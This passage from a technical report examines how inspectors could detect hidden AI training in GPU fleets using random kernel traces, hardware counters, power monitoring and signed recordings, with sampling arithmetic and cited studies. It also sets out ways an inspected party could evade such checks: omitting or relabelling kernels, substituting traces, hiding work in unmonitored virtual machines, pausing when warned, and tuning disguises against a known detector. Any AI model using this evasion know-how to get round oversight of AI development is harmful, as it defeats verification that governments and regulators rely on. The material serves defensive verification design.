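Fleet-wide tracing at Meta is older than these tools. *Datacenter-Scale Analysis and Optimization of GPU Machine Learning Workloads* (Wesolowski, Acun and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company, then called Facebook, logged hardware counters for nearly every job every ten seconds, usually with no more than 1% overhead. Facebook's performance experts could also trace any running job for a few seconds without the job owner's help.

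Google's fleet consists mainly of TPUs. In March 2026, Google's *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* introduced a continuous recording mode. The host keeps about 2 GB of trace data and constantly overwrites the oldest part, so an engineer who notices a problem can save the last 90 seconds or so. Google added this mode because short, manually started traces often miss brief events. *XProf* (Hundt, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) puts the profiler's general overhead below 1% across thousands of chips. For GPUs, OpenXLA's *XProf* puts it typically under 5% while profiling.

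Google's *XProf* (2026), a conference talk, adds that a shared clock synchronises thousands of chips. This would help an inspector who needs simultaneous traces from separate machines, for example to check that decode on one machine follows prefill on another.

In *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues divide Google's internal TPU work into training, real-time serving and bulk inference, which processes large batches with no user waiting. These categories suit capacity planning but can blur the distinction between training and serving that an inspector needs. For example, some machines in the bulk-inference group had to wait for weight updates in a setup where one model teaches another. Wongpanich and colleagues also warn that a busy chip isn't necessarily a productive one. A job can hold a chip while waiting for data, or keep it active all day on redundant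 calculations. Fleet utilisation figures therefore can't replace traces.

### What an inspector can borrow

These systems show that a company can trace a large fleet with tolerable overhead. Zoomer produces more reports in a day than most of the samples below require, and Strobelight's random timing and weights would work for an inspection with almost no changes.

The overhead of tracing a serving fleet is less certain. Tencent plans to extend ARGUS to serving but so far has used it only for training, including reinforcement learning. FLARE's tests also involved only training. An inspector looking for hidden training among serving machines would need overhead figures from those machines.

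These systems also assume a cooperative host, which is a bigger problem. ARGUS uses a program's command line and its identity in the distributed job to check whether it looks like a training worker, and skips it if not. This lets Tencent avoid tracing compilers and launchers, but ARGUS would also skip a training program with an unusual command line.

Dynolog has a similar weakness. PyTorch's *Automated trace collection and analysis* (2023) explains that a PyTorch program registers with Dynolog only if a start-up setting enables this, and then checks periodically for requests. The profiler counts training steps using hooks in PyTorch's standard optimizer class. If a program updates its weights with its own code, the profiler can't count the steps needed to fulfill a request for "five steps". A company could leave such gaps without tampering with the collection software.

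Zoomer's fixed trigger would be the easiest to exploit. A developer who knew about it could run an innocent job until step 560, then start the hidden one. Meta has no reason to worry about this, because its engineers want their jobs to be profiled.

### How many traces to take

Suppose a share p of all GPU time in a fleet is hidden training, and the inspector records n GPUs at independently chosen random moments. If the inspector reads every trace correctly, the chance of catching at least one piece of the training is:

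P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each trace misses with probability 1 − p, so all n miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1%, a 95% chance of detection takes 299 traces. In general, that chance takes about 3/p traces.

The total number of GPUs doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 traces are enough for 1% whether the fleet has 1,000 GPUs or 100,000. But agreements usually set limits in total operations, and a run of a given size takes up a smaller share of a larger fleet. The last column below assumes 10,000 GPUs, 30 days, and the 400 trillion operations per second from the previous section's example:

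| Hidden share of GPU time | Traces for a 95% chance | Size of the hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10²⁴ operations |
| 1% | 299 | 10²³ |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10²² |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10²¹ |

To have a 95% chance of catching a run at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's lower threshold of 10²² operations within a month, an inspector would need about 3,000 traces from this fleet, or 30,000 from one ten times as large. If the same run were spread over three months, its share of GPU time would fall by two-thirds, so the inspector would still need about 3,000 traces a month to have the same chance of catching it by the end. Smaller monthly samples would be enough only if the run lasted longer at the same share of GPU time, which would make it a larger run.

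Researchers use the same formula to check training records. In *SciCheck* (2026), a verifier re-runs randomly chosen segments of a claimed training run to see whether the developer computed them. With ten draws and a tenth of the segments faked, the formula gives the developer at most a 35% chance of passing, and the measured pass rates were 31–49%. With three-tenths faked, the limit was 3% and the measured rates were 2–4%. In 21 of the 22 faked runs that passed, the draws had missed every faked segment. In a similar example for fine-tuning and inference from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a client who checks 10 of 1,000 blocks has about a 65% chance of discovering that someone altered 100 of them.

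Each kernel trace covers only a few seconds, whereas the logged weight snapshots in Shavit's scheme would let an inspector look back over months. Suppose a hidden run uses 1% of the chips for three days in a month, or 0.1% of the month's GPU time. An inspector would need 2,995 random traces for a 95% chance of catching it. If every chip kept a permanent log, checking 299 random chips would give the same chance, provided the logs recorded something during those three days.

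### False alarms and a second look

The inspector will also make mistakes. If the inspector recognises only 80% of training traces, the detectable share falls from 1% to 0.8%, and the required sample grows from 299 to 373. False alarms are a bigger problem. If 1% of traces come from hidden training and the inspector mistakes 3% of the rest for training, a sample of 299 would produce about three real hits and nine false alarms.

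An honest fleet would also produce about nine false alarms, give or take three, so twelve flagged traces are weak evidence, and the inspector has to find out which of them are real. The problem gets worse for smaller runs. At a hidden share of 0.1%, the inspector would still expect about three real hits in 2,995 traces, along with 90 false alarms.

So the inspection needs a second stage. For each flagged GPU, the inspector could ask for a longer recording with matrix shapes, a communication log from the same job, and the compiler's output. If the second stage wrongly confirmed 1% of innocent cases, the nine false alarms would fall to an average of 0.09. If it also missed 10% of the real cases, the chance of catching the hidden training would fall only from 95% to 93%.

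This arithmetic assumes that errors in the two stages are independent. A program that uses gradients to select data but never updates a model could look like training in both a short trace and a long one. The second stage should therefore use different evidence, such as the code or where the gradients go, rather than just a longer trace.

The second stage also has to happen quickly. A hidden job might run for only an hour, so a follow-up the next day would find an ordinary serving engine. The company should have to keep the program files, logs and any stored traces for every sampled GPU until the inspector has finished with them.

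### How long each recording should last

A random moment during a training run won't always show every sign of training. If a part of the step lasts u seconds, the recording lasts w seconds and the whole step lasts T seconds, the chance that the recording catches some of that part is:

(u + w) / T, up to a maximum of 1

A one-second recording has a (0.2 + 1) / 10, or 12%, chance of capturing at least part of a 0.2-second weight update in a 10-second step. An inspector who accepted only weight updates as proof of training would need 2,495 one-second recordings, compared with 299 recordings long enough to show a full step.

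The backward pass is much easier to catch. If the forward pass takes about a third of the remaining time and the backward pass two-thirds, a one-second recording has a 75% chance of catching part of the backward pass, which reduces the number of recordings needed to 398. The other 25% of recordings would show only a forward pass or an update, and a forward pass alone could easily be mistaken for prefill.

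The training jobs in Tencent's case studies normally took about 4 to 30 seconds per step. A one-minute recording would cover at least two steps of the slowest job, and Google's 90-second buffer would cover three. At the volume Tencent measured for PyTorch's profiler, 299 one-minute traces would take up about 220 GB, which fits on a single disk. The slowdown would be brief, but it would affect more than the sampled GPU because GPUs in a training job have to wait for the slowest one.

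Long recordings are especially good at catching training that a developer spreads thinly between serving requests. The table shows three ways to hide the same 1% of GPU time, with ten-second recordings:

| Pattern of hidden training | Chance per recording | Recordings for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One block of 7.2 hours a month | 1.0% | About 300 |
| Three minutes every five hours | 1.06% | About 280 |
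| Half a second every 50 seconds | 21% | 13 |

A developer who wants to avoid detection would do better to concentrate the training in a few long blocks or on a few machines.

### Jobs that occupy many GPUs

The formula applies only to independent traces. Tools like Dynolog can easily record all eight GPUs in a server at once, but those GPUs usually work on the same job. An inspector who recorded 37 servers would therefore have 296 traces but only about 37 independent samples. The chance of detecting hidden training on 1% of the fleet would be about 31%, compared with 95% for 296 independent traces.

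Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of traces in each group and r measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. If the eight GPUs in each server produce identical traces, the design effect is 8, so the inspector would need 299 servers, or 2,392 traces. Recording one randomly chosen GPU on each of 299 servers takes less work. The same problem applies to time, since 299 traces from a single afternoon don't show what the GPUs do at night.

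Clustering also affects which jobs are sampled. At Facebook in 2021, Wesolowski and colleagues found hundreds of job types each week, but the ten largest used more than 70% of the resources. A random sample of 299 traces would include about 210 from those ten. An inspector who already understood them well might prefer to examine the rest more closely.

Suppose all the hidden training is in the smaller jobs, which use 30% of GPU time. Its share there is 3.3%, so 89 traces from that group give a 95% chance of catching at least one that shows training. The inspector shouldn't ignore the large jobs, though, because a developer who knew the plan would hide the training there. A reasonable compromise is to take about half the traces from each group and weight them as Strobelight does. With 149 traces from the smaller jobs, each represents 0.30 / 149, or about 0.2%, of the fleet's GPU time. If five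 of them showed training and none of the traces from the large jobs did, the estimate for the whole fleet would be 1%.

Another option is to sample jobs instead of GPU time. GPUs with the same role in a training job run the same kernels in the same order, so one trace can represent thousands of GPUs. Sampling jobs therefore suits the largest runs, which matter most to an agreement. Wongpanich and colleagues found that jobs using the largest numbers of chips took up a growing share of Google's fleet over a year. There can also be few enough jobs to check every one. Cui and colleagues counted 3,047 jobs in three months on more than 6,000 GPUs, or about 34 a day.

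One trace per job would miss a GPU that was doing something different from the others. ARGUS looks for such GPUs by comparing the durations of each kernel across GPUs with the same role. It measures how far one GPU's distribution would have to shift to match another's, and singles out a GPU that is far from all its peers. In a job on about 10,000 GPUs, a simpler comparison of phase durations identified eight GPUs whose calculations took about 5.7 times as long as the group's average. But in another job, ARGUS did not flag a GPU whose backward pass took 1.9 times as long, because differences in input image size could normally cause gaps of two to three times. Hidden work that slowed a GPU only slightly could be missed in the same way.

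Sampling by job also depends on a list of jobs, which normally comes from the company's scheduler. An inspector should draw the main sample from a list of the hardware and use the job list to add traces from large or unusual jobs.

### Keeping the timing secret

All these probabilities assume that the company can't tell when a recording will happen. If it gets even a short warning, it can pause the hidden training, and the inspector will find nothing however many traces the sample contains. Pausing would take up little GPU time. With 299 one-minute recordings a month on 10,000 GPUs, each GPU would have to pause less than once every two years on average, though a large job might have to pause all its GPUs whenever the inspector chose one of them.

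Live tracing almost always gives the traced program some warning. With Dynolog, the request passes through the host and the program before the recording starts. Wesolowski and colleagues observed that starting a trace could slow a job sharply for several seconds before the overhead settled below about 5%. They built in a warm-up period for this reason, but a program could also use the slowdown to detect the trace.

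Random timing helps, but the inspector also needs to choose moments that have already passed. The company would record all the time, and the inspector would later pick which minutes to examine:

1. The recording software saves a trace of each GPU for every minute.
2. The company promptly sends the inspector a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, so that it can't change the file later without the inspector noticing.
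3. Some days later, the inspector draws a random set of GPUs and minutes.
4. The company hands over those files, and the inspector checks them against the fingerprints.

A company that wanted to cheat would then have to falsify its recordings before it knew which ones would be checked. SciCheck uses a similar method. The developer first commits to the saved stages of its run, and the verifier then draws segments using random numbers the developer can't predict. If both sides want proof that the draw is fair, they could each choose a secret number, exchange hashes of the two numbers, then reveal the numbers and combine them to select the sample.

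ARGUS's compact traces would take up about 96 TB a day for a fleet of 10,000 GPUs, or 670 TB for a week. A company with that many GPUs could probably afford the storage. Google's buffer needs far less, but the inspector would have to request a file within about 90 seconds. A request that arrived in time would still capture what the machine had just been doing, even if the program stopped immediately.

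The permanent record would have less detail than a short PyTorch trace. For example, ARGUS doesn't get matrix shapes from CUPTI. An inspector could draw the first sample from the permanent record and then, for machines that looked suspicious, ask for live recordings that include shapes. If the training stopped as soon as the live recording began, the two records wouldn't match, and that would be worth investigating.

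The draw should also allow the same GPU to come up twice. If the inspector removed each GPU from the draw after checking it, the company would know which ones wouldn't be checked again that month.

### Missing traces and missing machines

Some requests will produce no trace because a server is down, a GPU has no job, or the recording software has lost data. ARGUS deliberately drops records when its buffers fill up, although Tencent hadn't seen this happen in production. Google's snapshots include a counter of lost trace data, which an inspector should ask for.

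The inspector should send each missing trace to the second stage, like a trace that looks like training, rather than replace it with a trace from another GPU. If hidden training takes up 1% of GPU time and the company declares exactly those GPUs "in repair", every trace it hands over will be clean. An empty but complete trace from an idle GPU is a valid result and doesn't count as missing. For a server in repair, the inspector could ask for power readings from the same period.

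A company could also leave machines off the hardware list. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, separates arms-control inspectors' task of establishing that the equipment list is complete from their task of establishing that the owner uses the listed equipment as declared. Random traces help only with the second. If all the hidden training happens on unlisted GPUs, even 30,000 clean traces would not reveal it.

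Communication records sometimes hint at unlisted GPUs. If a listed server has eight GPUs but its log records exchanges within a group of 16, the inspector can ask where the other eight are. This check would miss a separate cluster that never exchanges data with listed machines.

Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory, so that no owner can understate how many it has. This works best for new chips, because companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and governments may not be able to locate all of them.

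Parshall looks for unlisted machines through the electricity grid instead. A group of 16 H100s, the largest that could go unregistered under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal, would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, including cooling, which is as much as 20 American homes use. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six used power as steadily. Parshall concludes that utilities could almost always spot such a group if it had its own meter.

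Power theft in British Columbia provides some real-world evidence for this. Around 2010, illegal cannabis growers there were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used 20–40 kilowatts. The local utility compared readings along its power lines with those from customers' meters, which eventually let it cut the theft by more than 80%.

GPUs behind the meter of a factory or another large customer are harder to find. Parshall assumes that a host would need to use at least five times as much power as the hidden GPUs to conceal them. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations in two years at a single site would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts, and only about fifty industrial sites in the United States are large enough to hide that. Many more could hide a small group of GPUs. In many of Parshall's scenarios, finding at least one site of a hidden network would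 take roughly as many visits as the US workplace-safety agency makes now, about 30,000 a year. The estimate leaves out undeclared GPUs inside a declared data centre and sites that generate their own power off the grid.

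## Where a trace can be falsified

Random sampling helps only if the sampled traces are genuine. A trace passes through several layers of hardware and software before an inspector reads it, and whoever controls a layer can change it there. The inspected party often controls most of these layers.

### The path from chip to inspector

| Point | What it does | Who usually controls it | What the inspector has to trust |
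|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and firmware | Counts and times the work | Chip maker | The readings are correct |
| Driver | Passes readings to programs and decides who may read them | Administrator of the operating system it runs in | It passes everything on unchanged |
| Profiling library | Turns readings into a list of kernels | Whoever runs the program | It is an unmodified copy and covers all the GPU's work |
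| Application | Supplies names and shapes, and often starts the recording | Developer | The names and shapes match the work |
| Exported file | Stores the trace | Anyone who can write to the disk | Nobody changed it after the recording |
| Collection agent | Sends files to the inspector | Whoever runs the machine, unless the inspector installed it | It sends the right file, from the right GPU and time |

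The chip is the hardest layer for an owner to alter. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that these GPUs run only firmware (the chip's built-in software) NVIDIA has signed, and that the hardware then blocks changes to it until the next reset. An owner therefore can't easily install firmware that miscounts the chip's activity.

A correct count must still reach the inspector unaltered. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. They add that even the H100 has no sealed log (one that its owner can't alter).

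NVIDIA's help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* explains that the driver layer also determines who can read the counters. On virtual GPUs, a hypervisor setting controls this access for each virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's *Special Configurations*. Kernel tracing is on by default on virtual GPUs, but the results may be inaccurate after the host moves a virtual machine. An inspector who finds strange timings should ask about such moves before suspecting fraud.

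According to NVIDIA's documentation, Nsight Systems saves its report by default as an ordinary file in the working directory, and it produces summaries from a database it makes from that report. The inspector should ask for the original report and make the database on a separate machine, which removes one opportunity for edits. A signature on the finished file would show that nobody had changed it after it was signed, but the file would still contain any false entries from the driver or the application.

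### What a customer and an owner can alter

A cloud customer controls the application, its copy of the profiling library and the exported file, and may control the driver too. When a cloud company assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, only the driver inside that virtual machine can access the GPU, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe. A cloud company therefore shouldn't treat readings from inside the customer's virtual machine as its own records.

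The customer can't alter the records that the cloud company makes outside the virtual machine, such as power readings, network traffic and rental hours. Servers in large data centres normally have a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer with its own network connection, which technicians use for remote maintenance. It can usually report a GPU's temperature and some performance counters without going through the customer's software. If the customer's trace shows a nearly idle GPU but the cloud company's records show a busy one, the company has good grounds to investigate.

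A data-centre owner controls all of these records, including those from the management controller and the power meters, and can make them agree, so two matching records are not much better than one. The owner can also open the machines, and NVIDIA's security design doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. The inspector needs at least one source that the owner can't rewrite, such as a meter the inspector installed or a reading that the chip signs.

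### Five kinds of falsification

The simplest way to falsify a trace is to leave events out. The trace might lack certain kernels, a whole process or a few minutes of activity, and the rest could still be accurate. Events can also be missing for innocent reasons. Version 2026.6.1 of Nsight Systems added warnings about trace data lost when a program crashes or someone forcibly ends it, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. An inspector can expose omissions by comparing the trace with hardware counters, or with traces from GPUs that took part in the same exchanges. This assumes that nobody could cut the same events from both records.

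A trace can also cover one virtual machine completely and miss the rest of the server. Gloria Z points out that a hypervisor could start a second virtual machine that bypasses all monitoring, and that this machine would be undetectable from inside the monitored one. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each do 10^15 operations per second, diverting 1% of the capacity this way would yield 10^24 operations in just under four months. A record of how each physical GPU's time was used would expose the diversion, but it would have to come from the chip or from outside the server, because the hypervisor controls what is visible from inside each virtual machine.

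Relabelling keeps every event but gives some of them misleading names or annotations. It requires no access to the driver or the trace file, since developers choose the kernel names. An analyst can detect it from the order, durations and shapes of the kernels, or by comparing the trace with the source code. The first method assumes that those other fields are accurate. Matrix shapes, like names, come from the application, so a developer who falsified the names could have falsified the shapes as well.

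In a substitution, the inspector receives a genuine trace of different work, perhaps from another machine or an earlier day. A search for contradictions inside the file won't help, because there are none. The inspector needs a way to tie the record to a particular GPU and time, which a protected system could provide as follows:

1. The inspector sends the machine a fresh random number when the recording begins.
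2. Recording software that the inspector has approved makes the trace and adds the random number and the GPU's identity.
3. The hardware signs the result with a key that never leaves it.
4. The inspector checks the signature, the identity and the number.

The approved software must both make the recording and pass it on for signing. If it accepted any file, someone could get a new signature for an old trace. A machine that records continuously could receive a new random number every minute, which would also protect recordings the inspector selects later.

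This protection depends on the secrecy of the signing keys. NVIDIA fuses a private key into each GPU during manufacture, according to its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Gloria Z warns that anyone who obtains such a key, or who can certify new ones, could produce valid reports without the chip. In an agreement between states, the other side would have reason to worry about this if the chip maker's home country were one of the inspected parties.

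Someone could also edit the exported file. A careless edit may leave contradictions, such as kernels without matching launches, but a careful one may leave none. If the inspector received a cryptographic fingerprint of the file soon after the recording, the inspector can detect any later change. But if the company's own software computed the fingerprint, the inspector can't be sure it came from the unedited file. It would be safer for the approved recorder to sign the trace before it reaches the company's disk.

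Finally, a company could behave differently while someone is recording. It might pause its training or switch to a disguised version, and the trace would accurately record work that isn't representative. Signatures can't expose this. The best protection is to record all the time and choose afterwards which minutes to examine, which assumes the company can't predict or influence the choice.

### Three protections for monitoring

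Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a monitoring system needs in addition to a good classifier:

- The monitoring software must have a tamper-resistant way to read values from the GPU. Otherwise, an owner with enough control over the software could return invented ones.
- The machine must sign its transmissions with a key rooted in hardware and include a fresh random number, so that nobody can substitute or replay readings from permitted work.
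- The machine must verify the monitoring software when it starts, including the classifier. Otherwise, the owner could install a version that labels everything as inference.

Rahman and Tajdari didn't build these protections, and their accuracy figures are valid against a data-centre owner only if someone does. The table shows how much each one would help with kernel traces:

| Falsification | Tamper-resistant reading | Signed transmission | Verified software |
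|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving events out | Helps with anything the chip counts | Reveals missing messages if the machine numbers them | Prevents a dishonest recorder |
| Relabelling | No help | No help | No help if the application supplies the names |
| Substituting other work | Ties readings to a GPU | Prevents replay | Prevents new signatures on old traces |
| Editing the file | No help | Reveals changes after signing | Prevents changes before signing |
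| Behaving differently | No help | No help | No help |

Relabelling is a weakness specific to traces, because a kernel's name comes from the application, whereas a reading such as temperature comes from the chip. A protected path would therefore deliver a false name intact. One remedy would be for protected software to compute a fingerprint of each kernel's machine instructions when the program loads it. The inspector could then check the fingerprint against a list of code they had already examined.

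Verified software can still be altered or misconfigured. It is typically verified only once, at start-up, and Gloria Z notes that a compromised operating system could alter programs afterwards. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system, it stressed the danger of start-up settings that affect how a program behaves but aren't part of its signed fingerprint. An approved recorder with the wrong settings could leave out as much as one built to hide activity, so the fingerprint should cover the settings as well as the code.

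### The conflict with confidential computing

Confidential computing already provides some of what an inspector wants, including attestation, the hardware's signed report on its identity and the software it loaded. But it also switches off traces and counters, because they can reveal to the machine's owner what a customer's program is doing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists this among the basic properties of a protected environment.

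In NVIDIA's documentation, Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the GPU disables its performance counters in the full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer its behaviour. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* states that Nsight Compute can't profile a GPU in any confidential-computing mode. NVIDIA (2025) adds in its operations guide that firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems, and advises against timing work with CUDA events because the results are inaccurate.

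CUPTI may be a partial exception. According to NVIDIA, since CUDA 12.9 it can report the pauses when a GPU changes its encryption keys, so that profilers can allow for them in a timeline. This suggests that some software tracing still works in confidential mode, but an inspector should test it on the same chip and software version before relying on it. The trace would also look somewhat different from an ordinary one, because kernel launches take longer in this mode and copies between the host and the GPU may stop overlapping with other work. Gaps in the GPU lane would therefore be weaker evidence that someone had removed events.

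NVIDIA also offers a development mode that keeps the encryption but lets programs read the counters. NVIDIA (2025) states in its release notes that a GPU in this mode fails attestation, so an inspector can't get both the counters and a valid attestation. The GPU also has to start up in this mode, so an inspector couldn't switch to it for a surprise recording without first stopping the job and warning the company.

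A company may have good commercial reasons to use confidential computing on all its serving machines. When NVIDIA tested it with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on Blackwell Ultra GPUs, throughput fell by only 1.0–7.5%. An inspector therefore shouldn't treat missing counters as a sign of hidden training. An agreement should specify in advance what such machines must provide instead.

The most promising option is to run an approved recorder inside the protected environment and release only a summary or a verdict, much as a trace classifier on a neutral machine would. Chip makers would have to give the recorder enough access to the GPU, which might require a new mode. Without that access, the inspector could examine the attested program's code, which would expose more of the company's secrets than a trace, or rely on power and network measurements from outside.

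### When the company knows the detector

In their last round of tests, Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study the classifier it had to fool. They call this "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier.

Under a treaty, each side would probably get a copy of the detector as a condition of the agreement, because rival states are unlikely to accept a verdict from a detector they can't examine. A domestic regulator might keep its detector secret for a while, but a company accused of hidden training would want to see how the regulator reached its conclusion. It is therefore safer to design an inspection assuming that the inspected party knows how the detector works.

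A company with a copy of the detector can test disguises in private until one passes. This undermines the sampling calculations, which assume that each trace gives the inspector an independent chance of recognising the training. If a disguise fools the detector every time, 3,000 traces are no more useful than one. Before Rahman and Tajdari retrained the detector, such an evader escaped it up to 94% of the time in their tests.

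Even if the company knows how the detector works, the inspector can keep secret which GPUs it will check and when. Monfared and colleagues similarly randomise the schedule of the test calculations they send to untrusted GPUs. Suppose a disguise doubles the GPU time that training needs. A company that knew the inspection schedule could use the disguise for only a few minutes and add almost no GPU time. Without the schedule, it would have to use the disguise all the time, doubling the GPU time for the whole run.

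Secret timing works less well if the disguise is cheap or the company doesn't mind the cost. Rahman and Tajdari think that diluting training or padding it with idle time would be uneconomical for the largest models, but a government or a group planning serious harm might accept a slow and expensive run. Secret timing also doesn't help much against an owner who falsifies every record automatically, because it doesn't matter which records the inspector picks. Only protected recording or an independent measurement can expose this kind of falsification.

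The inspector can also keep old traces and examine them again when better detectors are developed. A company can test its disguise only against detectors that already exist. The risk of later discovery could deter a company that expects inspections to continue for years, though the discovery might come too late to stop the model's release.

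## Checking a trace against hardware counters

If someone deletes training kernels from a trace, the chip's hardware counters still include their arithmetic and memory traffic. An inspector can therefore calculate how much arithmetic and memory traffic the listed kernels required and compare the totals with the counters.

### Which counters to read

Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *ShadowScope*, sort the 82 events that NVIDIA's Volta GPUs can count into 13 categories. An inspector mainly needs four kinds of counter:

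| Counter | What it measures | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor-core activity | Clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units were working | Arithmetic implied by the matrix shapes |
| Memory traffic | Data read from and written to the GPU's main memory | Sizes of the weights, cache and other data |
| Link traffic | Data sent to other GPUs or the host | Message sizes in the communication log |
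| Instructions | Instructions executed, often by type | Instructions the listed kernels need |

An inspector has to convert some counters to bytes before using them. NVIDIA's memory counters record 32-byte sectors, so reading an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of 16-bit weights adds about 4.2 million to the count. AMD's *System Speed-of-Light* describes separate counters for requests of 32, 64, 96 and 128 bytes, so the inspector has to multiply each count by its request size and add the results.

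Instruction counts are useful because they don't depend on clock speed. A common matrix instruction on an A100 does 4,096 operations. Sending 4,096 tokens through that 8,192 × 8,192 layer takes 0.55 trillion operations, or about 134 million of these instructions. Newer chips have larger matrix instructions, so the inspector needs to know which instruction type the counter covers.

### Continuous sampling and per-kernel measurement

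In continuous sampling, software reads the counters at regular intervals while the job runs normally. NVIDIA's management library, NVML, provides these readings through its GPM feature. Another NVIDIA tool, DCGM, monitors GPUs across a data centre. NVIDIA's *GPU Telemetry with AIPerf* says DCGM comes pre-configured with Dynamo, the company's serving software, so some serving machines already have it.

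Per-kernel measurement, which Nsight Compute uses, is more precise but much slower, and it can't reveal a kernel that the tool didn't measure. An inspector looking for missing kernels should therefore start with continuous totals for the whole GPU, then use per-kernel readings to investigate any discrepancy.

Some continuous readings cover only part of the GPU's work. Almusaddar and colleagues used CUPTI's continuous mode, which counts only kernels in the same context as the profiler. A context is roughly one program's session on the GPU, so the profiler could miss a training job in a separate process. CUPTI also sampled so slowly that some short kernels had fewer than 20 readings. This matters less when the inspector needs only a one-minute total.

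### The consistency checks

The simplest check is for missing time:

elapsed time = time with a kernel running + idle time

The inspector adds up the kernel times in the trace, counting overlapping time once. If the trace shows kernels running for 36 seconds of a minute but the counters show the GPU active for 54, the trace is missing 18 seconds of activity. This check doesn't require matrix shapes or number formats.

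Someone could pass it by deleting a training kernel and lengthening the kernels around it. The next check would still find the missing arithmetic:

expected tensor-core activity = F / (P × t)

The tensor cores should be active for a fraction F/(Pt) of the trace, where F is the number of operations implied by the matrix shapes, P is the chip's peak speed for the number format, and t is the elapsed time. Suppose a one-minute trace from an H100 contains 12,000 trillion 16-bit operations. At a peak of 989 trillion per second, the tensor cores should be active about 20% of the time. If the counter shows 35%, roughly 8,800 trillion operations are missing from the trace, which would be enough to train an 8-billion-weight model on about 180,000 tokens.

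A smaller gap can have an innocent explanation, such as padding. A kernel with 128-row tiles may do twice the necessary work on a 64-row matrix, because the tensor cores process the padding in the same way as real data.

Clock speed also matters because a slower clock lowers the peak. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) notes that locking the clock would make readings easier to compare but use more energy or reduce performance. The paper instead corrects the readings afterwards with a simplified model of the clock frequency. An inspector could apply the same correction or record the clock speed alongside the counters.

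For memory, the comparison is:

bytes counted ≈ weights read + cache read + other data read and written

The measured memory traffic may be higher than expected if a kernel reads the same data twice, or lower if the data stays in the on-chip cache between kernels. The inspector should first measure these differences on known programs.

Link traffic should roughly match the communication log once the inspector converts message sizes into bytes sent. The link counter also includes exchanges that the log misses, such as those made by vLLM's own all-reduce kernels or inside a megakernel.

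### A decode trace with too much arithmetic

Suppose a trace shows an H100 decoding for 64 conversations, with 16-bit weights and one new token per conversation in each step. That is about 64 operations per byte of weights, and the H100 can read at most 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so memory speed limits the arithmetic to:

64 × 3.35 trillion = 214 trillion operations per second

This is about 22% of the H100's peak. If the tensor-core counter stays at 60%, the GPU is doing about 593 trillion operations per second. To reach that rate, decode would need 9.3 trillion bytes per second, nearly three times what the memory can deliver. Even if its other work kept the tensor cores 70% active, the GPU could have spent only about a fifth of its time on this decode job.

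Reading the key-value cache lowers the limit. With 64 conversations of 8,192 tokens each, the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example reads more cache than weights in each step. Because attention does little arithmetic per byte of cache, the average falls to 33 operations per byte, which lowers the limit to 11% of peak.

Other settings can raise the limit considerably. The table leaves out the cache and assumes no padding:

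| Decode settings for 64 conversations | Operations per byte of weights | Highest tensor-core activity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights and arithmetic | 64 | 22% |
| 8-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 128 | 43% |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 128 | 22% |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 256 | 87% |
| 16-bit weights, speculative decoding with three guesses | 256 | 87% |
| 8-bit weights, 16-bit arithmetic, three guesses | 512 | No limit from memory |

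Storing weights in 8 bits halves the data the GPU reads. If the arithmetic is also 8-bit, the tensor cores work twice as fast, so the percentage limit stays the same. Speculative decoding with three guesses quadruples the arithmetic for each weight the GPU reads.

A company could therefore explain a reading of 60% by saying that it used speculative decoding. It should have to declare such settings before the inspector reads the counters:

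- the number of conversations in each pass
- the number formats of the weights, the cache and the arithmetic
- the number of guesses per conversation, if it uses speculative decoding
- any prefill that shares a pass with decode
- the tile sizes of the main matrix kernels

The inspector can check some of these against the trace. Speculative decoding, for example, should increase the number of rows in the weight multiplications.

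This limit can reveal a large amount of hidden training but can easily miss a small amount. If decode keeps the tensor cores 15% active and the GPU spends 5% of its time on training at 40% activity, average activity rises only to about 16%, well below the 22% limit. Padding or a change in clock speed could also explain an increase that small. To find training on this scale, the inspector would need shorter sampling intervals, so that training makes up more of the work in some of them.

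### Wave: checking the size of a served model

An inspector can also use counters to check how large a served model is. At small batch sizes, a decode kernel reads each weight roughly once, so the number of bytes it loads is close to the size of the weight matrix. For example, a matrix of 1,024 × 4,096 16-bit weights takes up 8.4 megabytes, and multiplying a batch of four by it takes about 34 million operations. Together, the byte and operation counts constrain both the matrix size and the batch size.

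Wave, from sept-usc, uses this relationship to test claims about the minimum or maximum size of a model. Checking a minimum would help a cloud customer who pays for a large model and suspects the provider of serving a smaller one. Checking a maximum could help enforce a rule against serving models above a certain size.

Judging by how its tests define errors, the program searches for a model that would violate the claim but still fit the counter readings. The developers test each kind of claim at 0.75 and 1.25 times the model's true size:

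| Claim | Is it true? | Correct result | Error if the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.75 times the true size | Yes | No violating model fits | False alarm |
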